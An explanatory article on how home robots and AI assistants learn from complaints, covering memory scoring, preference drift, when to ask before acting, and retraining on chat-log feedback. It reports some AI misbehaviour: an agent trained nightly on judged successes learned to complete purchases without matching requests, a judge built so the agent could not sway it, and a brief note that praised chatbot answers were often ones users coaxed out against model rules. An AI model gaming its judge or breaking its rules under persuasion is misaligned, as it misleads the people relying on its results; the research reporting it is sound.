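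An assistant that always has a user's profile in view could also bring it up where it isn't wanted, as happened with the notes file. Chen and Paracha partly measured this by comparing each task with and without memory. On one set of personalised tasks, the assistant completed 12.5% only when it had Leto's memory, and 6.4% only when it didn't. Chance accounts for some of both figures, but they suggest that even a good memory can cause about one failure for every two it prevents.

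Leto also reduces its reliance on memories that seem to cause trouble. Each memory starts with a predicted usefulness, $u_0$, between 0 and 1. Whenever the assistant uses the memory, Leto records a 1 if the user's response is positive, such as a confirmation, or a 0 if it is negative, such as a correction. The score after $n$ responses, $o_1$ to $o_n$, is

$$u = \frac{k\,u_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i}{k + n},$$

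where $k$ sets how many responses the prediction is worth. Memories that score below a threshold no longer reach the assistant when a search finds them.

A larger $k$ makes the system react less to one complaint. Suppose a memory starts at 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5. If $k$ is 4, a single correction lowers the score to 0.48 and the memory drops out. If $k$ is 20, the score falls only to 0.57. A memory that drops out may not return, because its score can't rise while the assistant isn't using it. A complaint about an answer also lowers the score of every memory used in it. If the robot leaves out the jars and burns the toast, the parent's remark about the toast could make the robot drop the note about the jars.

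An assistant can choose the right preference and still fail to follow it. When Li and colleagues told assistants the correct setting, the assistants chose it almost every time. But for five settings, including brief answers and hidden reasoning, their behaviour matched the setting in only 60% of cases, compared with 95% for the others. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section listing three reasons. If a household robot does this, the parent will conclude that it didn't listen and may complain more forcefully. A robot that takes the second complaint as evidence that the lesson applies more widely would then overcorrect, when it only needed to carry out the original lesson properly.

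### How long should a lesson last?

Even a correctly learned preference can become outdated, which is called preference drift. The robot's note about the counter, for example, would no longer apply once the family bought a spice rack. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests how assistants handle preference drift, using invented conversations spread over six months in which events in a user's life change what they prefer. One of the wrong answers is the user's old preference, so the test can distinguish an assistant that never learned the preference from one that learned it but failed to update it.

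A designer could give every lesson an expiry date, but lessons last for very different lengths of time. Suppose half of all lessons about a visit stop applying within a week, while half of all lessons about a habit stop applying within two years. If the robot doesn't know which kind it has learned and thinks both equally likely, the chance that the lesson still holds changes like this:

| Time since the complaint | If it was about a visit | If it was about a habit | If the robot can't tell |
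|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 50% | 99% | 75% |
| A month | 5% | 97% | 51% |
| Six months | Under 1% | 84% | 42% |

Deleting every lesson after a month would discard one that is as likely to be right as wrong, but without any deletion the robot would still be cooling the house for a guest who left in the spring. Finding out whether a lesson is temporary or lasting helps far more than choosing a better deletion date. If the reason for the lesson is a visit, the robot can delete it when the guest leaves. Yang and Newman point out that a thermostat could detect guests fairly easily, although they also argue that no set of sensors will capture everything people intend.

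If the robot doesn't know the reason for a complaint, it can look for repetition. Jiang and colleagues separated lasting preferences from passing ones when they built user profiles from more than a million records of social media activity. They required 20 points of explicit evidence, at one point per action, for a lasting preference, but only 3 for a short-term interest. They treated an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change of mind. The point thresholds suit people whose activity leaves thousands of records a month, but a parent who complained about the jars once a week would need almost five months to reach 20, which is too long. A household robot can still require more evidence before making a lesson permanent, so that after one complaint it puts the jars back today but doesn't adopt a lasting rule.

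Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, take a different approach to ageing. Preferences usually change in part, so someone who starts to want longer answers still wants accurate ones. Their system forgets only where its predictions have gone surprisingly wrong. For each user, it keeps a running average of its errors, $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}} + 0.7\,\lvert \text{actual rating} - \text{predicted rating} \rvert$$

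When an error is larger than the average so far, the system becomes less certain only about the features behind that choice. Suppose the kitchen robot's average error is 0.1. It expects a rating of 0.9 for leaving the jars on the counter, but the spice rack has arrived and the parent's reaction translates to a rating of 0.2. The error is 0.7, so the robot should reconsider where the jars go but stay confident about the towels. The average error rises to 0.52, which makes the system more likely to try alternatives for this person.

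A terrible day at work could produce the same error. The robot would only become less sure about the jars, rather than conclude that the parent now wants them hidden, which is sensible when it doesn't know the cause of the complaint. The risk is that this system resolves uncertainty by experimenting, and experimenting with the spices is a bad idea when the parent is already cross.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the system on real people's ratings of language models' answers and simulated changes in some users' preferences. When preferences drifted moderately, the system scored 4.0 points higher than a method that always chose the answer with the best predicted rating. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that kept only recent feedback or discounted all feedback at the same rate. When preferences were stable, its caution barely lowered its score. However, the system received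 a rating after every choice, which no household will provide.

### Which remedies have been tried?

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Storing context and evidence with each lesson | Too wide, too long | Benchmarks and small constructed tests |
| Selective forgetting after surprises | Too long | Simulated changes of preference |
| Flagging exceptions | Too long | A proposal |
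| Reversible trials | All three | None in these studies |
| Showing people what the machine has learned | All three | Interviews with Nest owners, without a comparison group |

A record about the jars in *HabitusMem* might list Thursday's remark as the evidence, the kitchen as the scope and "active" as the status. On a test of 5,000 questions, these fields raised accuracy by only 1.3 points with one language model and 1.9 with another, compared with plain notes produced by the same kind of training.

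A smaller set of tests suggests why the gain was modest. The researchers wrote short histories on ten topics and checked both what the memory recorded and what the assistant then did. When a preference applied only when the user was with their partner, the memory recorded this limit every time. Asked about a time when the user was alone, one model respected the limit in all ten cases and the other in only two. When a new preference had replaced an old one, both models followed the new one in nine cases out of ten. But when the user had withdrawn a preference without replacing it, one model gave the right answer in one case out of ten and the other in two, although the memory had recorded every withdrawal.

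The models may do better with a replaced preference because the record includes what to do instead. If so, a robot should write "the jars go on the spice rack" rather than "the parent no longer wants the jars on the counter". It could also remove withdrawn lessons from the language model's input, so that obeying the withdrawal doesn't depend on the model. But an assistant may need the record to recognize what to avoid. In one of *HabitusMem*'s examples, a user asks the assistant to forget a love of modernist architecture. The assistant avoids three suggestions that refer to it in different words, which it can do only because it still has the record.

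A reversible trial would limit the damage from a wrong lesson without requiring the robot to recognise it in advance. The robot would record the old arrangement, apply the lesson for a set time and then review it. A trial suits the robot's guesses, but not the part of the lesson it is sure of, since the parent would be furious if the jars went back into the cupboard after a week. The robot could take the jars out of the cupboard for good, and leave the coffee tin out for a week to see whether anyone prefers it there. It would still have to interpret the family's silence at the end. Some changes also can't be undone, such as throwing away food.

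Showing people what the machine has learned has been tested the longest in real homes. Nest owners could see their thermostat's schedule on a phone, and at first many checked it often and removed entries they didn't like. When Yang and colleagues returned to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after installation, many people couldn't remember when they had last checked. When asked to look, five were surprised by what their thermostats were doing, including one man whose thermostat had been cooling an empty house at weekends.

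Most of these surprises came from old settings and misplaced trust in automatic features, not from wrongly learned preferences. But a wrongly learned preference could have gone unnoticed in the same way. Users would probably look at a page listing everything the robot has learned a few times in the first month, and rarely after that.

Yang and Newman suggest giving people short explanations while they are using the device. The kitchen robot could say, as it clears the counter, "I'm leaving the jars out because you couldn't find them on Thursday." The parent doesn't have to open a list to see what the robot learned, and can easily correct it then by saying, "That was before we got the rack." Yang and Newman didn't test this either, and people would soon complain about a robot that explained every object it left in place.

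## Should the agent ask, wait or act?

The robot infers from the parent's words that there is a 50% chance the problem is the jars and a 30% chance it is the post. The other 20% covers the teenager's dishes and the bad day at work, neither of which the robot caused. The robot could put the jars back now, ask the parent what they meant, or wait until morning to ask.

One way to choose is to compare the options' expected values. Suppose the right fix is worth 10 points to the parent and a wrong one costs 4, because someone has to undo it. Putting the jars back is then worth

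$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 4 = 3.$$

Sorting the post is worth only 0.2. Doing both is worth 3.2, hardly better than the jars alone, because at least one of the two fixes is always unnecessary.

If the parent's answer always reveals the cause, the robot makes the right fix in the 80% of cases where it caused the problem, and otherwise leaves things alone. That is worth 8 points, minus the burden of the question on the parent. The burden might be 2 points for a calm parent, which leaves 6, or 6 points for a tired and angry one, which leaves 2. By morning the burden is back to 2, but the parent has lost 1 point by going a night without the spices, so asking later is worth 5.

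The robot should therefore ask a calm parent at once and an upset parent in the morning. These numbers are invented, though, and some of them matter much more than others. For the upset parent:

| What changes | Act now | Ask now | Ask in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| The robot is 70% sure about the jars and 10% about the post | 5.8 | 2 | 5 |
| Waiting costs 4, because the parent is about to cook | 3 | 2 | 2 |
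| A wrong fix costs 20 | −5 | 2 | 5 |
| The parent corrects every wrong fix, at a cost of 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Answers are sometimes useless or wrong | 3 | 0.65 | 3.65 |

Acting becomes the best choice if the robot is more certain of the cause or the parent can't wait. Acting is as good as waiting if the parent reliably says "No, the post" after a wrong fix, because the correction gives the robot the same information as an answer. But people don't comment on most errors at home. If the parent corrects only 30% of wrong fixes, acting is worth 3.6.

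The last row assumes that the parent names the true cause 80% of the time, says something unhelpful 15% of the time and names a wrong cause the other 5%. The rates come from *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), which used them for a simulated helper. These rates lower the value of asking but don't change the order of the options.

Waiting overnight could also make the answer worse. *EgoAsk* (2026) had people teach a household robot about particular objects, and compared asking questions during the activity with asking them afterwards. It found tentative evidence that questions during the activity were more disruptive, but no significant overall difference. Some participants accepted the interruptions because they didn't want to rely on memory later, while others preferred to work undisturbed. One participant had already moved on to other objects while the robot was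 still asking about an earlier one. If the robot asks the next morning, it should therefore remind the parent what the question is about: "You couldn't find something last night. I'd moved the spice jars. Was that it?"

### When is a question worth its cost?

The kitchen calculation is a small example of what decision theorists call the value of information, meaning how much better a person or machine can expect to do by learning something before acting. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR on this idea. A language model proposes several things the user might want and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then imagines the user's answer to a possible question under each, and scores what the assistant would do next. REVOIR asks only if

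$$\text{value of acting after the answer} - \text{cost of asking and answering} > \text{value of acting now}.$$

ADAPT simulates cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. In this simulation, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for users it had no examples of. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44%, and it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked.

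In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. With every other method in the comparison, the total rose. However, all the users were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can't plan a series of questions.

Other methods ask whenever the agent is uncertain enough. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot with $n$ possible goals in mind asks if

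$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C\log n,$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of each goal and $C$ is the cost of interrupting. The left side, called entropy, is highest when every goal is equally likely. For the four possible causes of the complaint it is 1.14, and $\log 4$ is 1.39, so the robot would ask if $C$ were below about 0.82.

Unless the designer builds the stakes into $C$, this rule treats a misplaced jar and a discarded passport alike. Uncertainty can also make no difference to what the robot does. Learning whether the parent was cross about the dishes or about work would reduce the entropy, but the robot would leave the jars in the cupboard either way. In the test with factual questions, methods based on uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with one of the language models they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

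The way researchers score robots can also discourage useful questions. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks at every other step scores $0.9/1.5 = 0.6$, while one that is right 70% of the time and never asks scores 0.7. The formula penalizes every question equally, regardless of when the robot asks it, and gives a wrong action zero however much damage it does.

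Pathak and Krishna calculated when a robot arm should ask for help after a failure. Their model assigns a penalty of 1 to a correct repair, 11 in total to a wrong one, and 3 to a question. With these values, the robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. This threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

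They then gave these penalties to open vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Quadrupling the penalty for a question barely changed how often the models asked, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. In an earlier part of the study, models in three of the six cases tested chose "cannot be determined" between 78% and 100% of the time when it was last in a list of options, but at most 6% of the time when it was first. These were small models, and the strongest current ones may do better. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues saw a related problem in GPT-5.4-mini, which asked for fewer clarifications when it had more time to reason. It seems unwise to let a language model use its own judgment on whether to bother the parent. A designer could instead record how often the robot's guesses about complaints are right and use that rate in the calculation,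 although collecting enough cases from one household would take a long time.

Before asking, the robot should also look for the answer itself. When the simulated arm dropped something, a classifier could identify the cause 99% of the time from the arm's force readings, but at most 55% of the time from camera images. In the kitchen, the equivalent of those force readings is the robot's log, which it can search without disturbing anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that searching for missing information on one task saves a person's attention for the others, and that an agent can keep working while it waits for a reply, as the robot could by folding towels until morning.

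### Questions before acting, corrections afterwards

A question takes some effort from the parent today, but the answer may prevent mistakes for months if the robot remembers it. The agent that brought Kate her Coke uses PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback), a framework Liang and colleagues published in February 2026. When its notes lack something it needs to know, the agent asks a question and writes down the answer before acting. If the person objects to the result, a language model checks whether the objection contains personal information worth keeping. If it does, the agent merges that information into the most similar existing note or adds a new one.

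Their main theorem limits how many mistakes such an agent makes:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}_T] = O\big(K + \gamma\, T\, m^{-k}\big)$$

$\mathcal{R}_T$ is how many more mistakes the agent makes over $T$ jobs than an agent that always knows what the person wants. $K$ is how many times the person's preferences change, and $\gamma$ is the share of jobs that remain ambiguous after the agent has read its notes. On each of those jobs the agent asks $k$ questions, each with $m$ possible answers, and each answer cuts the chance of a mistake by a factor of at least $m$. The $O$ means that the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than the expression in brackets.

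The agent makes about one mistake each time the person changes their mind, plus the mistakes that remain on ambiguous jobs after its questions. Suppose it does 1,000 jobs, 200 of them ambiguous, and the person's preferences change four times. If it asks one four-way question per ambiguous job, then by the proof it makes at most $4 + 200/4 = 54$ mistakes on average. A second such question per ambiguous job would lower the limit to $4 + 200/16 = 16.5$.

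The agent needs both answers to its questions and corrections to its work. If it never asks, it has to guess on all 200 ambiguous jobs, and if it never learns from corrections, it keeps following outdated notes. In the simplest case in the proof, a person switches once between two options at a random time. An agent that ignores corrections then gets at least a quarter of the jobs wrong on average, whatever strategy it uses.

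Liang and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. In one, a simulated robot fetched and put away objects for 40 users with unusual preferences. In the other, an agent shopped online for 20 users and had to reject any product with even one unacceptable feature. The agents first learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and retested them.

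| Agent | Robot, first test | Robot, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot test, the agent that could only ask did worse after the change than an agent with no memory at all. It was confident in its notes, so it rarely asked and kept following them. In the shopping test, the same agent improved after the change, so asking alone doesn't always fail this badly.

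Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. Questions helped mainly by preventing many of the mistakes that agents otherwise made on their first jobs. That is still useful at home, where the first mistake may make the parent angry.

These results depend on very helpful users. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated user tells the robot that they used to prefer herbal tea, now prefer coffee, and would like the coffee instead. In the shopping test, a program names the feature that made the agent's choice wrong. The theorem also assumes that answers are truthful and that each correction lets the agent identify the right action, which a complaint like "I can't find anything" doesn't do.

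Suppose the parent complains about 30% of the robot's errors and only half of those complaints make clear what to do. The robot can then learn from 15% of its errors, so after each change of preference it will make nearly seven mistakes on average instead of one. It may not even store the complaint, since the language model that screens remarks could classify "I can't find anything" as containing no personal information.

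Liang and colleagues say that PAHF doesn't handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback, and they suggest that future agents could ask for clarification when they detect a conflict. Asking also seems useful when a complaint is vague. The current agent asks only before it acts, and at most once per task.

### What should the robot ask?

"What do you mean?" leaves all the work to the parent. "Was it the spice jars?" needs only a yes or no, and loses surprisingly little. If the parent says yes, the robot gains 10. If they say no, the probability that the post is to blame rises to 60%, and acting on that is worth 4.4. Before subtracting its cost, the question is worth

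$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4.4 = 7.2,$$

compared with 8 for an open question that always gets a full answer. The yes-or-no question is therefore better if it saves the parent more than 0.8 points of effort, which seems likely at the end of a hard day.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) turns ambiguous requests into suggestions of this kind. Its robot watches which physical tasks a person does alone and which they hand over. Asked to "help me with the laundry", it offered to pick up a sock from the floor for a user who had been asking for help with jobs that involved bending. In three scripted home scenarios with ten trials each, at least one of its top two suggestions suited both the user and the laundry in 9, 10 and 10 trials. But the suggestions took about a minute to produce, so an annoyed parent may have left the kitchen by then. The researchers judged the suggestions themselves.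 The system also learns from requests, not complaints.

A robot can also ask about the reason for a preference instead of asking about the object. Merker and colleagues have their robot ask about features that vary a lot when a person demonstrates a task. If the parent always keeps the spices within reach of the hob but turns the labels in all directions, reach probably matters to them. Whether the direction of the labels matters is less clear, because the parent may not care about it or may not have been paying attention.

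Merker and colleagues tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm that carried a mug. Before requesting new demonstrations, the arm named the feature it was unsure about, showed what it would do, or gave no guidance. The behaviour it learned improved only when it named the feature, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 covers the whole range from worst to best. In the other two conditions it got worse, by 0.016 and 0.018. These changes are small, and much of the benefit came from giving more weight to the named feature when learning from the new demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

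People didn't find it less work, either. Five preferred the arm that named the feature, five preferred the one that showed its plan and two preferred no guidance. The arm always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. A kitchen robot that asked about labels when the parent cared about reach would direct the parent's attention to the wrong thing. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters. After a complaint, that would be far more reasonable than asking the parent to demonstrate how to arrange the spices.

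Sometimes asking won't help, because what the person wants is clear but the robot can't do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that separates this case from ordinary ambiguity. The robot predicts the results of several possible movements and describes each in words. A vision-language model then estimates how well each fits the instruction, with "none of these" as an extra option. The robot keeps every option above a cut-off, set from earlier examples so that the list contains all the right options at least 85% of the time. If one movement is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks. If only "none of these" is left, it requests a physical correction and learns from it.

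On a task that involved placing a cup in one of two bins, a robot that asked for help succeeded with ambiguous instructions 15 percentage points more often than a similar system that relied on the model's own judgement. People guided the robot for 6% of its steps when it asked, compared with 10% when they decided when to step in. On a block-insertion task, the figures were 5% and 6%.

A kitchen robot that couldn't fit the jars onto a narrow shelf without knocking them over should ask someone to show it how, instead of asking again where they go. But Yuan and colleagues needed 80 labelled examples to set the cut-off, and few families would label 80 complaints. The 85% target also ignores how much a question would bother someone at that moment, so the robot would question an angry parent as readily as a calm one.

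### What should the robot say after a complaint?

Even if the robot leaves its question until morning, it can still tell the parent what it moved. It could say, "The spice jars are in the cupboard by the fridge. I moved them on Tuesday to clear the counter." The parent doesn't have to answer. If the jars were the problem, the parent can start cooking, and if not, they have lost a few seconds.

Such a reply can have several parts. An acknowledgement shows that the robot heard the complaint, a repair deals with the immediate problem, and an explanation gives the reason for what happened. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied repair and explanation with 162 people online. Each read one of six stories in which a household robot couldn't do exactly what someone had asked. For example, it had to put the groceries on the table because another member of the family was painting the counter.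 Everyone judged four versions of the robot's response:

| Robot's response | Judged its action appropriate | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No action and no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| An alternative action, with the type of problem | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| An alternative action, with the reason for the problem | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| An alternative action, with the reasons for the problem and for its choice | 76.5% | 93.2% |

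Trust and satisfaction were significantly higher when the robot tried an alternative, and higher still when it also gave reasons. The robot acted in all of the last three versions, so the rise from 47.5% to 76.5% presumably came from the explanation. But no version explained the problem without also acting on it, so the study can't separate the effect of acting from that of explaining.

People disliked some alternatives despite the explanations. In one story, the robot couldn't walk the dogs, so it opened the back door and let them out, and 65% of responses called this inappropriate. In another, it filled the dining-room vase with flowers from the living room, so someone would have to refill the other vase. People also disliked a robot that cleaned the counter after learning the user's routine without the user's knowledge, and one called it "creepy". So a kitchen robot perhaps shouldn't mention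 that it overheard the parent complaining to the other adult.

In a second study, 24 people talked to a real robot about similar stories. Seven of the eight who considered safety risks thought the risks were severe, and most of the eight wanted the robot to stop and tell someone before trying anything else. When the risk was extra work, people wanted the robot to continue only if a mistake would be easy to fix. By that standard, the robot could put the jars back without asking, but it should check before moving the medicines.

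Both studies used imagined situations, and the robot's problem was usually an obstacle or conflicting instructions. People may be less forgiving when the robot caused the problem by moving things without being asked, and the parent may hear "I wanted to clear the counter" as an excuse.

An apology for what happened on Tuesday may help there, but it doesn't change what the robot does the next time it clears the counter. Lee and colleagues accept that apologies can be part of an explanation, but point out that a robot can't simply "apologize and do better" after every failure. The wording of an apology also commits the robot to a view of what went wrong. "I'm sorry I hid the jars" has a 50% chance of being about the wrong thing, while "I'm sorry you couldn't find what you needed" fits any of the causes.

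A robot should be especially careful about what it promises when a parent complains that it moved the spice jars. "I'll never move your things again" is too broad, and the parent will probably soon regret accepting it. "I'll ask before I move the spices" is better, but only if the robot has stored that lesson and will follow it. If the robot makes that promise and then moves the jars again without asking, the parent will have good reason to be angrier than the first time.

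## Can complaints be used to retrain the model?

When the robot writes "keep the spice jars in sight" in its notes, the language model that reads them doesn't change. A maker could instead retrain the model on complaints, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds (not the weights in a reward function). *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by how long feedback lasts. A critique that a model reads while it works affects one task, or several if it is saved in memory. Training on the critique affects everything the model does afterwards.

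One reason to retrain the model is that assistants often fail to find or follow their notes. Another is that a fault that annoys one family probably annoys thousands of others, who shouldn't each have to write the same note. But retraining is harder to undo. A family that buys a spice rack can delete its old note about the spice jars, but if the model was retrained on that preference, nobody can find it among billions of weights and remove it.

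One option in between is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a maker adds to a model and trains while the model's own weights stay fixed.

| Where the lesson goes | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A note about one person | That person | Edit or delete the note |
| A table that all users share | Everyone who makes the same request | Remove the entry |
| An adapter for one household | Everyone in the home, possibly in every chore | Return to an earlier copy, which loses later lessons too |
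| The shared model | Every household | Return to an earlier model or train again |

### What Alexa learned from repeated requests

By 2019, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa was learning from dissatisfaction on a large scale, using a shared table. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which treats a rephrased request as a sign that the last response failed. For example, Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and apologises, and the person tries again with "play imagine dragons".

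The system used three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. It split them into sessions in which no more than 45 seconds separated one request from the next, and converted each request into a structured form so that different wordings of the same request counted together. It then built a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each request to each possible next one. A session counted as a failure if the person cut Alexa off with "stop" or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle the request, and as a success otherwise.

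For a request $s$, the system scores each possible replacement $t$:

$$\text{score}(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t)\,\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} P(\text{reach } t \text{ from } s \text{ in } n \text{ steps})$$

Suppose 100 people say "play maj and dragons" and none of them gets the right music. Forty then try "play imagine dragons", which works 90% of the time, 20 settle for "play pop music", which works 95% of the time, and 40 give up. Multiplying the share of people who try each new request by its success rate gives a score of 0.36 for the band and 0.19 for pop music. Leaving the original request alone scores 0. From then on, Alexa would silently replace the request with "play imagine dragons" for everyone.

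The system updated the table daily and removed rewrites that did significantly worse than the original requests. When annotators checked 5,679 rewrites, 93.4% were accurate, compared with 55.2% for a neural network trained on successful rephrasings. In a live comparison lasting more than two weeks, the rewrites reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, 11.8 rewrites made things significantly better for each one that made them worse.

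This works because almost everyone who seems to say "maj and dragons" wants the same band, so customers can correct the system for each other. It works less well for tastes that differ from home to home. Suppose robots put the spice jars away in 100 homes and 55 families move them back to the counter. A shared table of corrections would send the jars to the counter in all 100 homes, which would be wrong in 45.

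Some of Alexa's bad rewrites look like this kind of mistake. The system changed "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs", and it changed a request for Lil Wayne's album Carter Five to a request for Carter Four. Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that the logs may cover a period when a request usually failed and people asked for something similar instead. The system then wrongly treated their second choice as what they had meant.

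In one of the good rewrites, the system changed the complaint "don't ever play that song again" to "thumbs down this song", a command that Alexa could carry out. The table supplied only the meaning of the words, which is the same for everyone, while the person still decided which song to reject.

### Is dissatisfaction in chat logs good training data?

Chat logs contain far more complaints than any household produces, so they are the best place to test whether retraining on complaints improves a model. These tests have produced conflicting results.

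Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled 109 conversations from two public collections. More than half of the later messages in a conversation contained feedback, and little of it was positive. They counted outright complaints, rephrased requests and requests for missing details as negative feedback.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label larger samples. On the conversations they had labelled themselves, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback, so much of the noise entered before training began. Praise had a different problem, because in the collection where people came to compare models, many of the praised answers were ones the user had persuaded the model to give against its rules.

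Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests, either from the request alone or from the request and the user's complaint. They trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers to the original requests. The table shows the results of training on one of the collections, WildChat, tested on 80 short questions (MT-Bench) and on longer, more complex requests from real users (WildBench).

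| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The version trained on the content of the complaints did best on short questions but worst of the three trained versions on complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already say clearly what the person wants, and that training a model to act on unstated wishes may make it follow instructions less closely. That would be a form of overcorrection, as when one user's complaint that an answer was too short teaches the model to give longer answers to everyone who asks something similar.

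In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) got better results by using complaints only to identify unsatisfactory replies. They used about 11,000 of these replies. For each one, the model being trained wrote a new answer, and the training made that answer more probable relative to the old reply. They then repeated this with the improved model. After two rounds, the WildBench score of a model with 7 billion weights had risen from 48.7 to 51.7, and that of a model with 14 billion from 55.1 to 58.3. In a longer test, the smaller model kept improving until the fourth round, while two rival methods peaked after the first. One of these methods used replies that had satisfied people, and its WildBench score fell to 37.9 after two rounds.

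On AlpacaEval2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. When corrected for judges' bias toward long answers, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. Most of that smaller gain came from a warm-up on 491 conversations in which a complaint had led to a better answer. The warm-up alone raised the corrected rate to 42.1%.

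It isn't clear how much the complaints contributed. The method worked nearly as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaints. It also worked on a dataset with no users, in which GPT-4 had scored the answers. The larger model scored 59.3 on WildBench after training on that dataset, higher than it scored after training on real complaints. The replies that people complained about came from older versions of ChatGPT, so a newer model's own answer may usually have been better, whatever the user thought.

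Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests miss its usefulness. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, and also collected 1,000 cases of real feedback. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised each answer with and without feedback, and a stronger model compared the two revisions. The last column covers only the cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other didn't.

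| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real feedback, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a mistake. It tended to favor changes in style over corrections to content, and it did worst on errors that a similar model couldn't have found on its own. The figures for real feedback are less certain, because an automatic check decided whether each problem had been fixed, and that check agreed only weakly with a human annotator (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement).

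In a smaller test with planted errors, even a bare complaint provided about a third of the benefit of a full correction. The small model fixed 49.2% of the errors without feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, and 80.8% when told how to fix it.

Judges' blind spots can't fully explain the results of Liu and colleagues, though, because the same judge, GPT-4, scored both of their benchmarks and the scores improved on one. Whom each complaint should apply to may explain more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to other people who ask the same thing. They removed the rest, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues kept such complaints, so a model could learn to answer every request for pasta with a vegan recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only revision, not training,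 and revising an answer for the person who complained doesn't change the answers other people get.

All three results could therefore be right. A better test would train separate copies of the same model on complaints that apply to everyone, on personal complaints, and on old replies that nobody complained about. People or automatic tests, rather than a model judge, would check whether the same faults recurred in new requests and whether unrelated answers had changed. If general complaints helped and personal ones did harm, the dispute would mostly be about how to filter complaints.

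### When thanks teach the wrong lesson

A household robot could also train its own adapter every night on what happened that day. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this in 127 simulated runs, some lasting a year, with models small enough to run on a phone. In most of the runs, the agent shopped online for 30 simulated customers a day. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had counted as successes, and each morning it took a test of 50 tasks that it never trained on.

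The agent started at about 13 points out of 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome of each purchase, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed near that level. The agent mainly learned to complete purchases. It bought something in 19% of test tasks at first and 99% after two weeks, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before.

A household robot won't have access to the true outcome of everything it does, so Kongsilp tried other ways of judging results. One used a separate small model that read only the request and the user's reaction, never the agent's work. It rated the reaction as good or bad, or gave no rating. The nightly training never changed this model, so the agent couldn't make its ratings more lenient.

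| Judge | Simulated users | Score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Plain-spoken | 63 | 61 after a year |
| The agent itself | Plain-spoken | 27 | Not tested |
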